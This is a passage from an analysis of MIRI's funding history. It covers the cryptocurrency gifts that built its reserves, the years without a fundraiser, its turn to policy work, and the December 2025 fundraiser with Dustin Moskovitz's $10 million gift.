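The anonymous investors matter much more. If all of them were effective altruists who gave for that reason, the narrow share for 2013 to 2024 would double from 29% to 58%. MIRI describes them only as cryptocurrency investors, so the records support the lower figure.

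### Six years without a fundraiser

After 2021, MIRI paid for its work mainly from its reserves. Contributions to MIRI fell to $1.6 million in 2022, $1.2 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024, while it spent between $5.3 million and $6.9 million a year. It ran no fundraisers between 2019 and 2025, which MIRI (2025) attributed to the support it had received in 2020 and 2021.

Most of those reserves came from cryptocurrency. MIRI's net assets rose by $20.1 million in 2021, almost exactly the value of the two big gifts. Without those gifts, MIRI would have run out of money around the end of 2023 if it had spent the same amount.

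MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned to public communication and policy in 2023. MIRI (2024) explained that it now considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced AI research. Open Philanthropy had been paying for technical research, but MIRI had savings, so it did not need approval from Open Philanthropy or any other large funder before changing its plan. Some grantmakers might have approved the new plan anyway, so this shows that MIRI had the means to act independently, but it does not show that MIRI defied anyone.

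The old donors also kept a formal say in how MIRI was run. Edwin Evans, a donor since 2004, chaired its board from at least 2014 to 2022 and was still a member in 2024. Another donor, Blake Borgeson, was also on the board by 2018.

In December 2025 MIRI tried to raise $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of it. Returning donors supplied 62% of the unmatched total, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI suspected that a weak cryptocurrency market had reduced gifts.

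Two larger gifts followed early in 2026. In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the target, and Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million. The anonymous donor is presumably the Ethereum investor MIRI has since added to its list of largest contributors with the date 2026.

| Source, December 2025 to early 2026 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0 million | 61% |
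| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| About 350 donors to the fundraiser | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | 10% |

Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, so he is as much a technology donor as Thiel was. He is also the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. MIRI announced the $10 million as his own gift, so a definition that counts only organisations would exclude it. Including that gift, he and Open Philanthropy have given MIRI nearly $26 million, more than any other source in its history. Evans also gave to the December fundraiser, more than 21 years after his first known gift.
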